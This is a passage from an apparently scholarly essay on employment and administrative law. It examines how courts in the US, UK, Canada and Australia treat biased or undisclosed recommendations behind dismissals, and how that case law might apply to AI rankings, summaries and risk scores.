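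The UK Supreme Court held that the real reason was the whistleblowing, which made the dismissal automatically unfair. Lord Wilson held that when someone senior to the employee determines that the employee should be dismissed for one reason but hides it behind an invented one, the hidden reason is the reason for the dismissal in law, even if the decision-maker acted in good faith. This goes a little further than *Staub* in one respect, since the court replaced the signer's reason with the manipulator's rather than treating the manipulator as a further cause. But the court had deliberate deception in mind, and the rule does not obviously cover a manager who gives an unfair account in good faith.

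The Court of Appeal had taken a different approach to discrimination in *CLFIS v Reynolds* (2015). Dr Mary Reynolds, the 73-year-old chief medical officer of an insurer, lost her contract after colleagues gave a senior manager a critical presentation on her work. She argued that her age had influenced the colleagues and that the court should consider everyone's motives together. Lord Justice Underhill disagreed, holding that the court had to examine the motives of the person who made the decision, and that the manager had not acted because of her age. If a colleague had supplied a damaging report because of her age, the report was itself discriminatory, and she could have sued over it and claimed for the loss of her contract, but she had not brought her case that way.

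Underhill worried that a combined test would be unfair to the decision-maker. British equality law can make individual employees liable for their own discrimination, so under that test an innocent manager could be found liable for a colleague's prejudice. His solution keeps blame with the person who deserves it, but it requires the worker to identify the tainted report in time to bring a claim over it. A worker dismissed on the basis of a software summary of many colleagues' comments may not know whose comment to complain about.

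In *Ramphal v Department for Transport* (2015), the influence came from advisers and there was no unlawful motive. The department was investigating Mr Ramphal, an aviation security inspector, over his expenses and use of hire cars. The investigating manager, Mr Goodchild, was also to decide the outcome, and had never handled such a case. His first draft accepted much of Ramphal's explanation and proposed a final written warning. Over the following months, human resources staff commented on successive drafts. Harsher findings replaced the favourable ones, misconduct became gross misconduct, and the recommended penalty became dismissal.

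A tribunal upheld the dismissal, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal sent the case back because nothing in the new evidence seemed to explain such a complete change. It held that human resources staff may advise an investigator on law, procedure and consistency of penalties, but should leave the question of guilt to the investigator. An employee under investigation is entitled to expect that the conclusions are the investigator's own.

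*Ramphal* is a useful precedent for dismissals that a manager drafts with an AI assistant. If the assistant rewrites the manager's findings as well as the grammar, it may do what the human resources staff did, and successive drafts would again be the best evidence. At Andon Market, by contrast, the AI system made the proposal and staff commented on it. Ramphal did not have to prove that anyone disliked him for a forbidden reason, because the statutory test is whether the employer acted reasonably.

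### Canada and Australia: how close the adviser was

Courts that review government decisions usually ask whether a reasonable, informed observer might think the decision-maker was not impartial. If so, they can set the decision aside without proof of actual bias. When the suspicion falls on an adviser, the result depends largely on how much the adviser contributed to the decision.

*Baker v Canada* (1999) concerned removal from a country. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had worked illegally in Canada for eleven years and had four children there. She asked to stay on humanitarian grounds. A junior immigration officer wrote notes on her file, partly in capital letters, that dwelt on her mental illness, the number of her children and the likely cost to the welfare system. A senior officer refused the request. When Baker's lawyer asked for reasons, the department sent the junior officer's notes.

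The Supreme Court of Canada set the refusal aside. Justice L'Heureux-Dubé held that the duty to be impartial applies to every officer who plays a significant part in a decision, including subordinates who only review the file and make a recommendation. The notes suggested that stereotypes had closed the officer's mind. She also treated the notes as the reasons for the decision, because the department had given no others. If an agency adopts an AI system's assessment without writing its own reasons, a court may likewise treat the assessment as the agency's reasons and judge the decision by its wording.

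The High Court of Australia reached the opposite result in *Hot Holdings v Creasy* (2002). A minister in Western Australia had granted a mining exploration licence on his department's advice. An official in the department owned shares in a company that stood to gain from the licence, but he had only a peripheral part in the advice, and the minister did not know about the shares. A majority held that a fair observer would not suspect that the minister's decision was biased. Justice Kirby dissented. Under the majority's approach, the answer could be different if the person with the interest wrote the advice that the minister accepted.

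*Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015) was such a case of close involvement, although the interest was not financial. Tania Isbester's dog had bitten someone. A council officer, Kirsten Hughes, helped prosecute Isbester and, after the conviction, sat on the three-member panel that considered whether to destroy the dog. Another member held the formal power to decide. The High Court unanimously set the decision aside because a person who has acted as accuser may be unable to give up that role, and Hughes's part in the deliberations affected the whole decision. The US Supreme Court was much more willing to trust the investigating board in *Withrow v. Larkin*.

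Under these cases, an AI system that ranks public servants for removal would be a central adviser, since the officials may see only the names near the bottom. Apprehended bias is also easier to apply to software than *Staub* is, because the challenger need not prove a motive. A court would still have to decide whether a program can show partiality. It might look instead at the people involved with the program. A vendor whose fee rises with each post an agency cuts has a financial interest in the advice and, unlike the shareholder in *Hot Holdings*, the vendor may have produced all of that advice.

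### Whether software can have an unlawful motive

Under *Staub*, a recommendation taints a decision only if the recommender had a forbidden motive and intended the removal. Software may rank older workers lower because of patterns in its training data, without anyone having wanted that result. Even Alito's rule, which attributes a rubber-stamped decision to the recommender, cannot establish a forbidden motive if the recommender has no mind and so cannot have motives.

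The simplest solution is to look for the motive in a person who built, configured or prompted the system. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the discrimination statutes, sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023. In such a case the software carries out an intention that somebody else had already formed, like Posner's typing secretary. A federal judge took a similar approach in the humanities grants case, treating ChatGPT as the government's instrument.

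The same reasoning applies to prompts. Suppose a manager who resents an employee's military leave tells an AI system to reconsider whether that employee is "the right fit", and the system then recommends dismissal. The manager has the motive and the intent, and the recommendation is the foreseeable result. An innocent executive who approves it is in Buck's position. This may be easier to prove from prompt logs than from an unrecorded conversation.

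Attribution fails when nobody intended the bias. A developer may know that a model ranks older workers lower and sell it anyway. Under *Staub*, a person intends consequences that they believe are substantially certain, so the developer might have intended the removals, but that does not establish a forbidden motive. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about job preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished acting *because of* a harmful effect on women from acting in spite of it. A developer who accepts a known disparity to save money has probably acted only in spite of it.

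Some discrimination law depends less on motive than the word "discrimination" suggests. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), a public employer required women to pay more into its pension fund because women, on average, live longer. The employer had accurate statistics and showed no evident hostility, but the Supreme Court held that it had broken Title VII by treating each woman differently because of her sex. Software that takes age or sex as an input and lowers a person's score for it could fall under the same rule, and no one would have to prove that the software had a motive. The difficult cases involve proxies, such as gaps in employment or hours logged, which carry some of the same information.

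One can also argue that an AI agent's written reasoning should count as evidence of a motive, as a supervisor's remarks do. Courts already infer human motives from statements, timing and the treatment of comparable people. If an agent's log gave "frequent medical absences" as a reason for dismissal, a court might reasonably treat that as the ground on which the employer acted. But a language model's stated reasons may not describe what produced its answer, so a log may omit such remarks even when the absences influenced the recommendation. A better test is to rerun the recommendation with the protected fact removed and see whether the result changes, which no one could do with Lehnst or Mulally. That test shows causation, which is what the worker most needs to show in many claims. It does not show that the software intended the dismissal in Scalia's sense, and none of the courts discussed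 above has had to decide whether software can.

### Unequal effect without intent

Workers can avoid the question of motive by claiming *disparate impact*, a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Under Title VII, the worker identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that it refused to adopt.

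The first major suit of this kind over dismissals concerns the layoffs at Meta. According to an employers' briefing published by Mondaq, 26 current and former employees filed the complaint in July 2026, after the company announced about 8,000 redundancies. They allege that AI systems chose people for dismissal partly by keystrokes, activity data and use of AI tools. Someone on medical or parental leave cannot accumulate any of these. They do not allege that Meta fed medical information into a system. Meta denies the allegations.

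Meta relies on human approval, which is a weaker defense against a claim of disparate impact than against a claim of bias. If a list already ranks people returning from leave too low, managers who choose from it honestly will still reproduce the disparity unless they depart from the ranking often enough to remove it.

Disparate impact has its own limits as a remedy for tainted recommendations. A claim usually requires enough decisions for a statistical comparison, so the one worker dismissed from Andon Market could hardly bring one. Disparate impact does not protect whistleblowers such as Jhuti. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so workers who prove disparate impact are limited to remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. In age cases, the employer can defend a practice by showing that it rested on a reasonable factor other than age,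 which is easier than proving business necessity.

The federal government has also stopped supporting disparate-impact liability. As Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*, the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025. In April, Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Justice Department removed the theory from its rules for federally funded programmes that December. None of this amended Title VII, which includes disparate impact in its text, so workers can still bring private claims, and several states have their own laws. Workers have lost powerful federal support, but this changes less in AI cases than it might seem to, since Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) counts no EEOC suit over an employer's use of AI even before the order.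 The report presumably classes iTutorGroup's age cut-off as ordinary software.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

A third approach holds the software supplier responsible for the software's recommendations. The test case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which is about hiring, but the statutes involved also cover dismissal. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them, in one case at night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

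Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination statutes did not cover it. The EEOC (2024) filed a brief supporting Mobley. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead because the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Workday could be liable as its customers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to its software the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. It made no difference to Lin whether the agent did the task with software or with a person reading résumés.

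Lin tested the point with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin observed that, without agency liability, nobody would be liable for it. This is the cat's paw problem again, with the biased recommender outside the company. She nevertheless dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not adequately alleged that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with the allegation of biased training data, made those claims plausible.

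Agency normally requires that the employer control the agent, but an employer usually cannot see how a vendor's model works. Chang argues that employers keep enough control because they can override individual results, reconfigure or disable features, audit the output and end the contract. But most business customers can cancel a service, and that does not make every supplier their agent. Chang therefore also distinguishes vendors whose software takes a substantial part in the decision from those that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring. On that test, a company that sells rankings of staff for redundancy is more likely to be an agent than one that sells time clocks. The maker of a general-purpose language model that a customer has set up to manage a shop is harder to classify.

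Lin has since allowed most of the case to continue. In May 2025 she provisionally certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 or over, so that they could receive notice and choose to join. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 she held that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute, although two federal appeals courts have held that they cannot. Dismissed employees do not face that obstacle, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims from existing employees in 2005. Lin also refused to strike allegations about the promotion and retention of staff. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that on 22 June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. She also kept a disability claim based on proxies,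 which Mondaq says include patterns consistent with medical leave and recovery. She dismissed a new race claim because the plaintiff had added it without asking permission.

In May 2026, Lin's court refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. It held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had curated the tests and used the results to give legal advice. Mondaq's briefing recommends that other employers arrange their audits in the same way. If they do, the people best placed to know whether a recommendation was tainted will often be able to keep that information private.

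Workday's main defence is now that people at its customers made the decisions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026. In one, the company opposes a class action that it says could include millions of applicants. In the other, it asks Judge Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer chooses and configures the features, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

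That last comparison would be damaging if it measured rejection rates, but the reported outcomes were only rejection or silence, which most unsuccessful applicants get from any employer. The argument about human decisions is stronger, particularly against a class action, because some recruiters may have followed the scores and others ignored them. It is not a complete answer, because in *Staub* both Buck's own judgment and the supervisors' reports were causes of the dismissal. Lin has not ruled on whether the tools discriminated or on either motion, which she will hear on 9 March 2027.

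## The view that the fault lies in what the person was not shown

A worker can rarely prove that a recommender was biased without first learning that someone made a recommendation. On a procedural view, the real wrong is that the worker could not see the recommendation and answer it before the decision. That makes the decision defective even when the recommender was honest and right. A recommendation the worker could see and answer in time does no harm, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. This view suits AI systems well, because the worker does not have to prove that software has a motive.

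### The right to answer an adviser

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a version of this view in *Gonzales v. United States* (1955). Gonzales, a Jehovah's Witness, claimed exemption from the draft as a conscientious objector. His local draft board refused, after asking mainly about his religion's teachings and his job at a steel plant that made war materials. When he appealed, the appeal board referred the claim to the Justice Department. The department's hearing officer thought Gonzales seemed sincere, but had joined the Witnesses too recently, and too close to his draft registration, for the objection to be genuine. The department recommended refusal for that reason and did not send Gonzales a copy of its recommendation. The appeal board unanimously ruled against him, and a court convicted him after he refused to join the armed forces.

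Two of the three dissenting justices relied on the fact that the recommendation was only advisory. Justice Clark, writing for the majority, drew the opposite conclusion from it. The Court had already let the department prepare its recommendations informally because they were not binding, so Clark reasoned that an applicant must be able to rebut the recommendation when it reaches the body that makes the final decision. Gonzales had every reason to prepare arguments about his religion's teachings and the steel plant. He also had an answer on timing, since he maintained that he was a Witness before he registered, but he did not know that he needed to give it.

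The government argued late in the case that Gonzales could have read the file after the decision and asked the local board to reopen his claim. Clark called this "too little and too late", because a person may want to argue a case and not just correct errors in someone else's account, and because a local board would hesitate to reopen a claim that the appeal board had just rejected. Dismissed workers who don't see a recommendation until they appeal are in much the same position.

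Clark based the right on the draft statute and its regulations, read in the light of "basic fair play", rather than on the Constitution. He also noted that mailing a copy and accepting a reply would cost little. In a second draft case called *Gonzales v. United States*, the registrant had been able to answer the recommendation before the appeal board, but he also wanted the hearing officer's report and the FBI report behind it. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction without them in 1960. The right therefore covers the recommendation but not everything that went into it, which is a serious limit when the recommendation is a single number.

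### *Stone* and the undisclosed memoranda

In federal employment cases, judges turned the same idea into a constitutional rule about *ex parte communications*, meaning information that reaches the decision-maker without the affected person's knowledge. The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Stone v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1999). Milton Stone, a bank examiner, admitted signing doctors' names on four leave forms. The agency's notice listed the forms, an earlier 30-day suspension and a reprimand. The agency told the deciding official to rely only on the notice and its supporting file, and to let no one introduce new information. Stone discovered only after his removal that the proposing official had sent the deciding official a memorandum about him, and that another official had written a second one urging his removal.

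The court held that such a message violates due process if it gives the deciding official "new and material information". It listed three factors to weigh:

- whether the message contained new information or only "cumulative" information, which repeats what the record already holds;
- whether the employee knew of the message and had a chance to respond to it;
- whether it was of a type likely to put undue pressure on the official to rule in a particular way.

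The factors are used together to judge whether the message was so serious and so likely to cause prejudice that no employee should have to lose a job under those conditions.

Courts usually overlook a *harmless error*, a procedural mistake that made no difference to the result. The government wanted Stone to prove that the memoranda had influenced the official and had probably changed the outcome. The official had sworn that he would have removed Stone anyway. The Federal Circuit refused to apply a harmless-error test. Notice and a chance to reply are the constitutional minimum, so a removal without them is invalid whatever the merits of the case, and the employee stays on the payroll until the agency repeats the process properly.

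The refusal also has a practical justification. An official can easily swear that a memorandum made no difference, and a dismissed employee can hardly disprove it, particularly if courts discourage questions about how officials reason. And no one can know what the employee would have replied. Stone admitted the forgeries, but he could still have argued for a lighter penalty.

The court sent the case back to the Merit Systems Protection Board to decide whether the memoranda contained anything new and material. The Board closed the case with the single word "Dismissed".

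### *Ward* and the choice of penalty

Thomas Ward, a maintenance mechanic for the Postal Service, shouted at a supervisor in August 2008 and disobeyed her instruction to stay in her office. His removal notice cited only this incident. Before ruling, the deciding official talked to three supervisors and a manager, who described earlier outbursts. The official later testified that this "recurring pattern" gave him little confidence in Ward's future work and convinced him that no warning or suspension would help.

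The Board agreed that the official should not have used the earlier incidents, but it held that a message about the penalty alone did not breach due process, and it upheld the removal after its own review of the penalty. In *Ward v. United States Postal Service* (2011), the Federal Circuit called the distinction between penalty and charge arbitrary, because an employee can lose the job just as surely through information that raises the penalty to dismissal as through information about the charge. The Board had to apply the *Stone* factors, and if the conversations had introduced new and material information, the Postal Service had to start the removal process again.

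*Ward* also describes a weaker, non-constitutional protection. A federal regulation bars an agency from considering reasons that its notice left out, but an employee who relies on the regulation must show that the breach probably changed the agency's conclusion. An employee who brings the constitutional claim does not have to show this.

An agency can avoid both problems with little effort. The Merit Systems Protection Board confirmed in 2026 that an agency may cure a potential violation by giving the employee notice of the new information and a chance to answer it.

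### *Graviss* and the superior's email

Judges have found it harder to agree about a message that conveys a superior's wish but no new facts. They disagreed in *Federal Education Ass'n-Stateside Region v. Department of Defense* (2016), usually known as *Graviss*. Karen Graviss taught preschool children with disabilities at a military school at Fort Knox. Two classroom aides reported that she had physically restrained a child. The principal forwarded a report to her superior, John Curkendall, and to his superior, Frank Calvano. Calvano replied to both that "we need to try and terminate her" for corporal punishment and insubordination. About two weeks later the principal proposed removal on a narrower charge, and Curkendall ordered it. Graviss learned of the email years later, during arbitration.

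The arbitrator found that Curkendall had decided independently. Curkendall had disagreed with Calvano in other cases, and both men denied that the email was an order. But two of the three appeal judges found a violation. Judge Dyk wrote that Curkendall learned something new from the email, that his boss wanted Graviss gone. The test for pressure was objective, so the email only had to be of a type likely to create pressure, whatever Curkendall felt. Calvano wrote it before the formal proposal, but this made no difference because he was already contemplating one.

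Judge Plager dissented. He thought new information must concern the facts of the incident, and Calvano had added none. If a superior's opinion counted, he argued, a manager who had discussed an employee with the boss could never decide that employee's case, and agencies would have to send every disciplinary matter to an outsider. He feared supervisors would stop having conversations that a well-run agency needs. He also thought the arbitrator's hearing had given Graviss a full chance to respond to the email.

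Dyk had a fair reply to the concern about ordinary conversations. He accepted that a deciding official will usually know the employee's history, and cited *Norris v. SEC* (2012), in which the official had learned of earlier misconduct before the disciplinary proceedings began and the court found no violation. An agency could also let its managers talk freely and then attach the email to the notice. But the arbitrator pointed out that showing Graviss the email sooner would not have removed any bias it caused, which is a problem for the procedural view as a whole. She could have disputed Calvano's reasons, but Curkendall would still have worked for Calvano.

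The 2016 ruling is no longer law. In October 2017 the full court vacated it and agreed to rehear the case, in *Federal Education Association v. Defense*. Shortly before the argument, the judges noticed that Graviss's petition might have arrived too late. It had reached the court on 23 June 2015, one day after the deadline, and the original panel dismissed it for that reason in *Federal Education Association v. Defense* (2018). Plager dissented again, writing that *Stone* was "less than clear" on the question and that agencies and employees still had no answer. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in *Graviss v. Dep't of Def* (2019).

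Kyen Hill, a dismissed Pentagon police officer, tried to use the ruling anyway. While his removal was pending, a senior officer had copied the deciding official into emails that reported a fresh complaint about Hill and suggested putting him on administrative leave. In *Hill v. Defense* (2026), a decision that does not bind later panels, the Federal Circuit said Hill was wrong to rely on a vacated opinion. It found no violation because the emails did not press for a particular outcome. That reason is weak, because the complaint was surely new information, and under *Ward* pressure is only one factor. The administrative judge had also found no sign that the official relied on the complaint.

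*Rueter v. Commerce* (2023), a binding decision, supports some of Dyk's reasoning. The court repeated that the *Stone* test is objective, and it found no violation even though the proposing official had privately emailed the deciding official a timeline of events.

### An outside opinion on known facts

The closest precedent for an undisclosed AI assessment is the case of Jacob Johnson, a firefighter at an Air Force base in Texas who failed a random drug test for oxycodone. He said that his mother had moved in with his family, that each of them took several pills, and that he must have swallowed one of hers by mistake. The deciding official, Lieutenant Colonel Charles Fletcher, did not believe him. Fletcher asked his wife, a registered nurse, and his brother-in-law, a nurse practitioner, how likely such a mistake was, and they put the likelihood at "slim to none". Fletcher dismissed Johnson,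 who heard about the conversations only at the arbitration hearing more than a year later.

In *Johnson v. Air Force* (2022), the Federal Circuit held that this violated due process. The Air Force relied on *Blank v. Department of the Army* (2001), in which an official had interviewed staff only to confirm and clarify what was already in the record. The court distinguished that case because Fletcher's relatives had given him "new opinions on the evidence". The opinions were material because they concerned the central question, whether to believe Johnson. Fletcher's earlier doubts about the story did not help the Air Force.

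The decision weakens Plager's argument that only new facts count. It does not fully prove Dyk right, because the nurses gave a professional judgment on a disputed fact, whereas Calvano had expressed a preference about the result.

### Secret scores in Houston

Public-school teachers in Houston knew their scores but could not check them. From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" model, which estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the estimates with software that compared the average growth of a teacher's students with the state average. The software then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to produce an index. A score between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from average, and a score under −2 put the teacher in the lowest category. The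 teachers' expert pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 meant practically the same thing but received different ratings.

The district relied heavily on the index. It made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts and set a goal of retaining no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It also judged principals partly on whether it met that goal. The union and nine teachers sued.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith described how little anyone outside SAS could check the teachers' scores. SAS kept its source code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores, and admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own. Even the teachers' expert, who had much more access than any teacher, failed to reproduce them. The district also told teachers that it could not correct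 one person's score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982). Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over positive drug tests and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court overturned the dismissals, even though the controllers knew the laboratory's methods and could cross-examine its director. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because drug testing was routine and widely accepted, whereas researchers were still arguing about whether value-added scores measured good teaching.

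The district replied that a score was only "one factor" that a hearing officer might consider or ignore. Smith found this hard to believe because the district's policies defined an ineffective teacher by the score. His answer would also apply to a company that describes its AI ranking as advisory but gives managers a target for removing the people ranked lowest.

Smith allowed the procedural claim to go to trial but did not find the district liable, and no trial took place. He used "accuracy" to mean only that the software had used the right data and done its own calculation correctly. The teachers also argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure of teaching, but they lost that claim because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". On this reasoning, a teacher who could check every figure might still lose their job because of a poor measure. Smith did not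 specify how much disclosure would have been enough.

The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop dismissing teachers on "unverifiable" scores (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. According to the teachers' union announcement, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the promise applies only while a teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score. The president of the Houston union expected this to end dismissals based on such scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

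### An example: the AI summary with a risk score

Suppose a federal agency proposes to remove an employee for three unauthorised absences, and she replies in writing. Before ruling, the deciding official receives a one-page AI summary that the employee never sees. The first half lists the absences with their dates, and the second half scores her risk of further misconduct at 82 out of 100.

The list of absences is probably harmless. It is cumulative, like the interviews in *Blank*, and the employee has already had a chance to answer it. A bare list of dates also puts no pressure on the official. But a language model can easily add an opinion while condensing a file. A summary that calls the absences "an escalating pattern" or the employee's explanation implausible gives the official, as Fletcher's relatives did, an assessment that was not in the notice.

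The agency might argue that the score is cumulative too, because the software calculated it from the disclosed absences. *Johnson* is a good answer, since the nurses were also assessing an explanation that Johnson himself had given. If the software used other data, such as door-badge records, both the data and the conclusion are new. The employee did not know about the score, so the second factor also favours her.

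It is less certain that the official was under pressure. Software does not have the authority over an official that Calvano had over Curkendall. But if senior managers bought the system and count how often officials depart from it, the score carries some of their authority, as the Houston scores did for principals. Even without pressure, the employee has a strong case, because the score bears on whether she is likely to reoffend, and the official in *Ward* wrongly relied on undisclosed evidence about much the same thing. If a court agrees, the agency cannot save the removal with a statement that the official had already made up his mind.

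The agency would have a better argument if the official had seen the score on a routine dashboard for months before the absences, because it could then compare the score to the background knowledge in *Norris*. The comparison is imperfect because *Norris* concerned past misconduct that an official happened to know about, whereas a score is a prediction. The safest course is either to delete the score or to send it to the employee, with the data behind it, and wait for her reply.

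### When disclosure is not enough

Sending her the score may not help much. Gonzales could have attacked the department's reasoning because the department gave its reasons. An employee who learns only that a system scored her at 82 can correct the input data and describe circumstances missing from it, but she cannot say where the assessment went wrong. The appeals court that covers Texas requires a school district to give a teacher enough detail about the cause of dismissal to "show any error that may exist", and a score alone does not give her that detail.

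Defenders of the procedural view can reply that an official should not rely on anything the employee has no real means of contesting. This is consistent, but it turns a rule about disclosure into a ban on some kinds of evidence, some of it possibly accurate. *Banks* suggests a less drastic solution. The controllers did not need to understand the chemistry, because another laboratory could have tested the same samples. An agency could similarly let an employee's expert rerun the scoring system with corrected or altered inputs. The expert would then have a real chance to find errors, even if nobody could explain the model's reasoning. However, a dismissed employee may not be able to afford an expert.

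Vendors may refuse such access to protect their trade secrets. The Houston district argued that due process did not allow teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith agreed, but held that a company's secrets do not permit a public employer to violate its employees' rights. If a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". This puts the burden on the employer, which chose the vendor and can demand better contract terms.

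Other courts may tolerate more secrecy. Smith mentioned *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a judge consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing because the score did not determine the sentence. An agency could defend a secret score in a removal case on the same ground. Under *Ward*, though, relying on undisclosed information can violate due process even if it is one consideration among several.

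Disclosure does not cure bias either. Vincent Staub, the Army reservist, knew about his hostile supervisor's warning and disputed it, but his dismissal stood. On a strictly procedural view, he had his chance to answer. The Federal Circuit took that view in *Kammunkun v. Defense* (2026). It rejected a dismissed employee's claim that the deciding official was not impartial, because the employee had received notice and an opportunity to respond, which was all *Loudermill* required.

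The largest gap is that most workers have no constitutional right to see a recommendation. Only public employees with a property interest in their jobs have that right. Everyone else must rely on contracts or on statutes that require notice and explanations.

Even the protected group may be shrinking. FEDmanager's *MSPB Upholds "At-Will Article II Removals" Despite Conflict with CSRA* describes a 2026 ruling in which the Merit Systems Protection Board accepted that the statutory protections could not constitutionally apply to dismissed immigration judges. The government did not claim that the protections were invalid for all federal employees.

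Federal employees who keep the right may also struggle to enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* reports that the Board granted only 17% of petitions for review in 2024. FedSmith's *What Federal Employees Need to Know as MSPB Recusals Undermine Review Process* (2026) adds that the Board cannot act in nearly 40% of the cases where employees seek review, because one of its two members has stepped aside.

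## The view that human approval proves little, and the view that recommendations improve decisions

Notice and disclosure help a worker only if the official who reads the worker's reply might still change the decision. Sceptics of human oversight doubt that most reviewers would, and they think a reviewer's signature mainly makes a flawed tool look acceptable. Defenders of recommendations reply that the sceptics are comparing the reviewer with an ideal one, when the real alternative is a manager working alone, who treats similar people differently and is often prejudiced.

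### Approval as cover for a flawed tool

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that assign people a role in automated government decisions. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. An agency can avoid such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Another fourteen rely on officials' freedom to reject the tool's advice. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input, which roughly means that the reviewer can overrule the tool, understands it and weighs the other evidence. Green argues that research supports none of these safeguards, because people tend to accept bad advice and override good advice, and explanations can increase their trust in a wrong answer.

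Green thinks such policies also do harm, because they let an agency praise a tool's accuracy and then point to the human reviewer when anyone criticises it. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected. He finds the same contradiction in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court said that a risk score must not determine the sentence. There is no reason to use a score that can never change a sentence, and if the score can change one, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply. An employer that calls its ranking of staff "only one input" faces the same problem.

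Even a reviewer who caught every error would leave some objections unanswered. For example, a manager who checks the keystroke count does not address the complaint that an employer should not judge people by their keystrokes at all.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using a tool, the agency would have to publish evidence that the tool suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and get approval from the public or an elected body. Software could handle most of the task where it is reliable and the decision follows fixed rules. People would decide without the tool where it is unreliable and the decision calls for discretion. They would also do so in mixed cases, unless trials show that the tool improves their decisions. The trials would start with lay volunteers and move on to practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring its reviewers after adopting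 the tool.

Most removals call for discretion, since a proven offence rarely dictates the penalty. Under Green's scheme, an agency would therefore have to run these trials before showing a deciding official any AI recommendation. Green says much of his analysis extends beyond government, but the scheme is harder to apply to private employers because a company has no city council to approve its software.

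### The person nearest the machine

Defenders of the signature say it gives the affected person someone to hold responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this is often the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

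One of her cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had chosen to use the system and admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

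Dismissals differ from these cases in some ways. Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and employers usually pay for an unlawful dismissal whoever approved it. Managers also have more time than the pilots of Air France Flight 447, another of her examples, who crashed less than five minutes after ice blocked their speed sensors. But an employer can remove that time by asking a manager to review 200 recommendations by Friday, and can then discipline the manager for missing a bad one.

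### Recent versions of the argument

Some regulators now accept part of the sceptics' case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes and should not deflect accountability. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advised organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone and to design the oversight accordingly. Its position is milder than Green's, as it said in a checklist that how well oversight works depends significantly on how organisations design and implement it (EDPS, May 2026).

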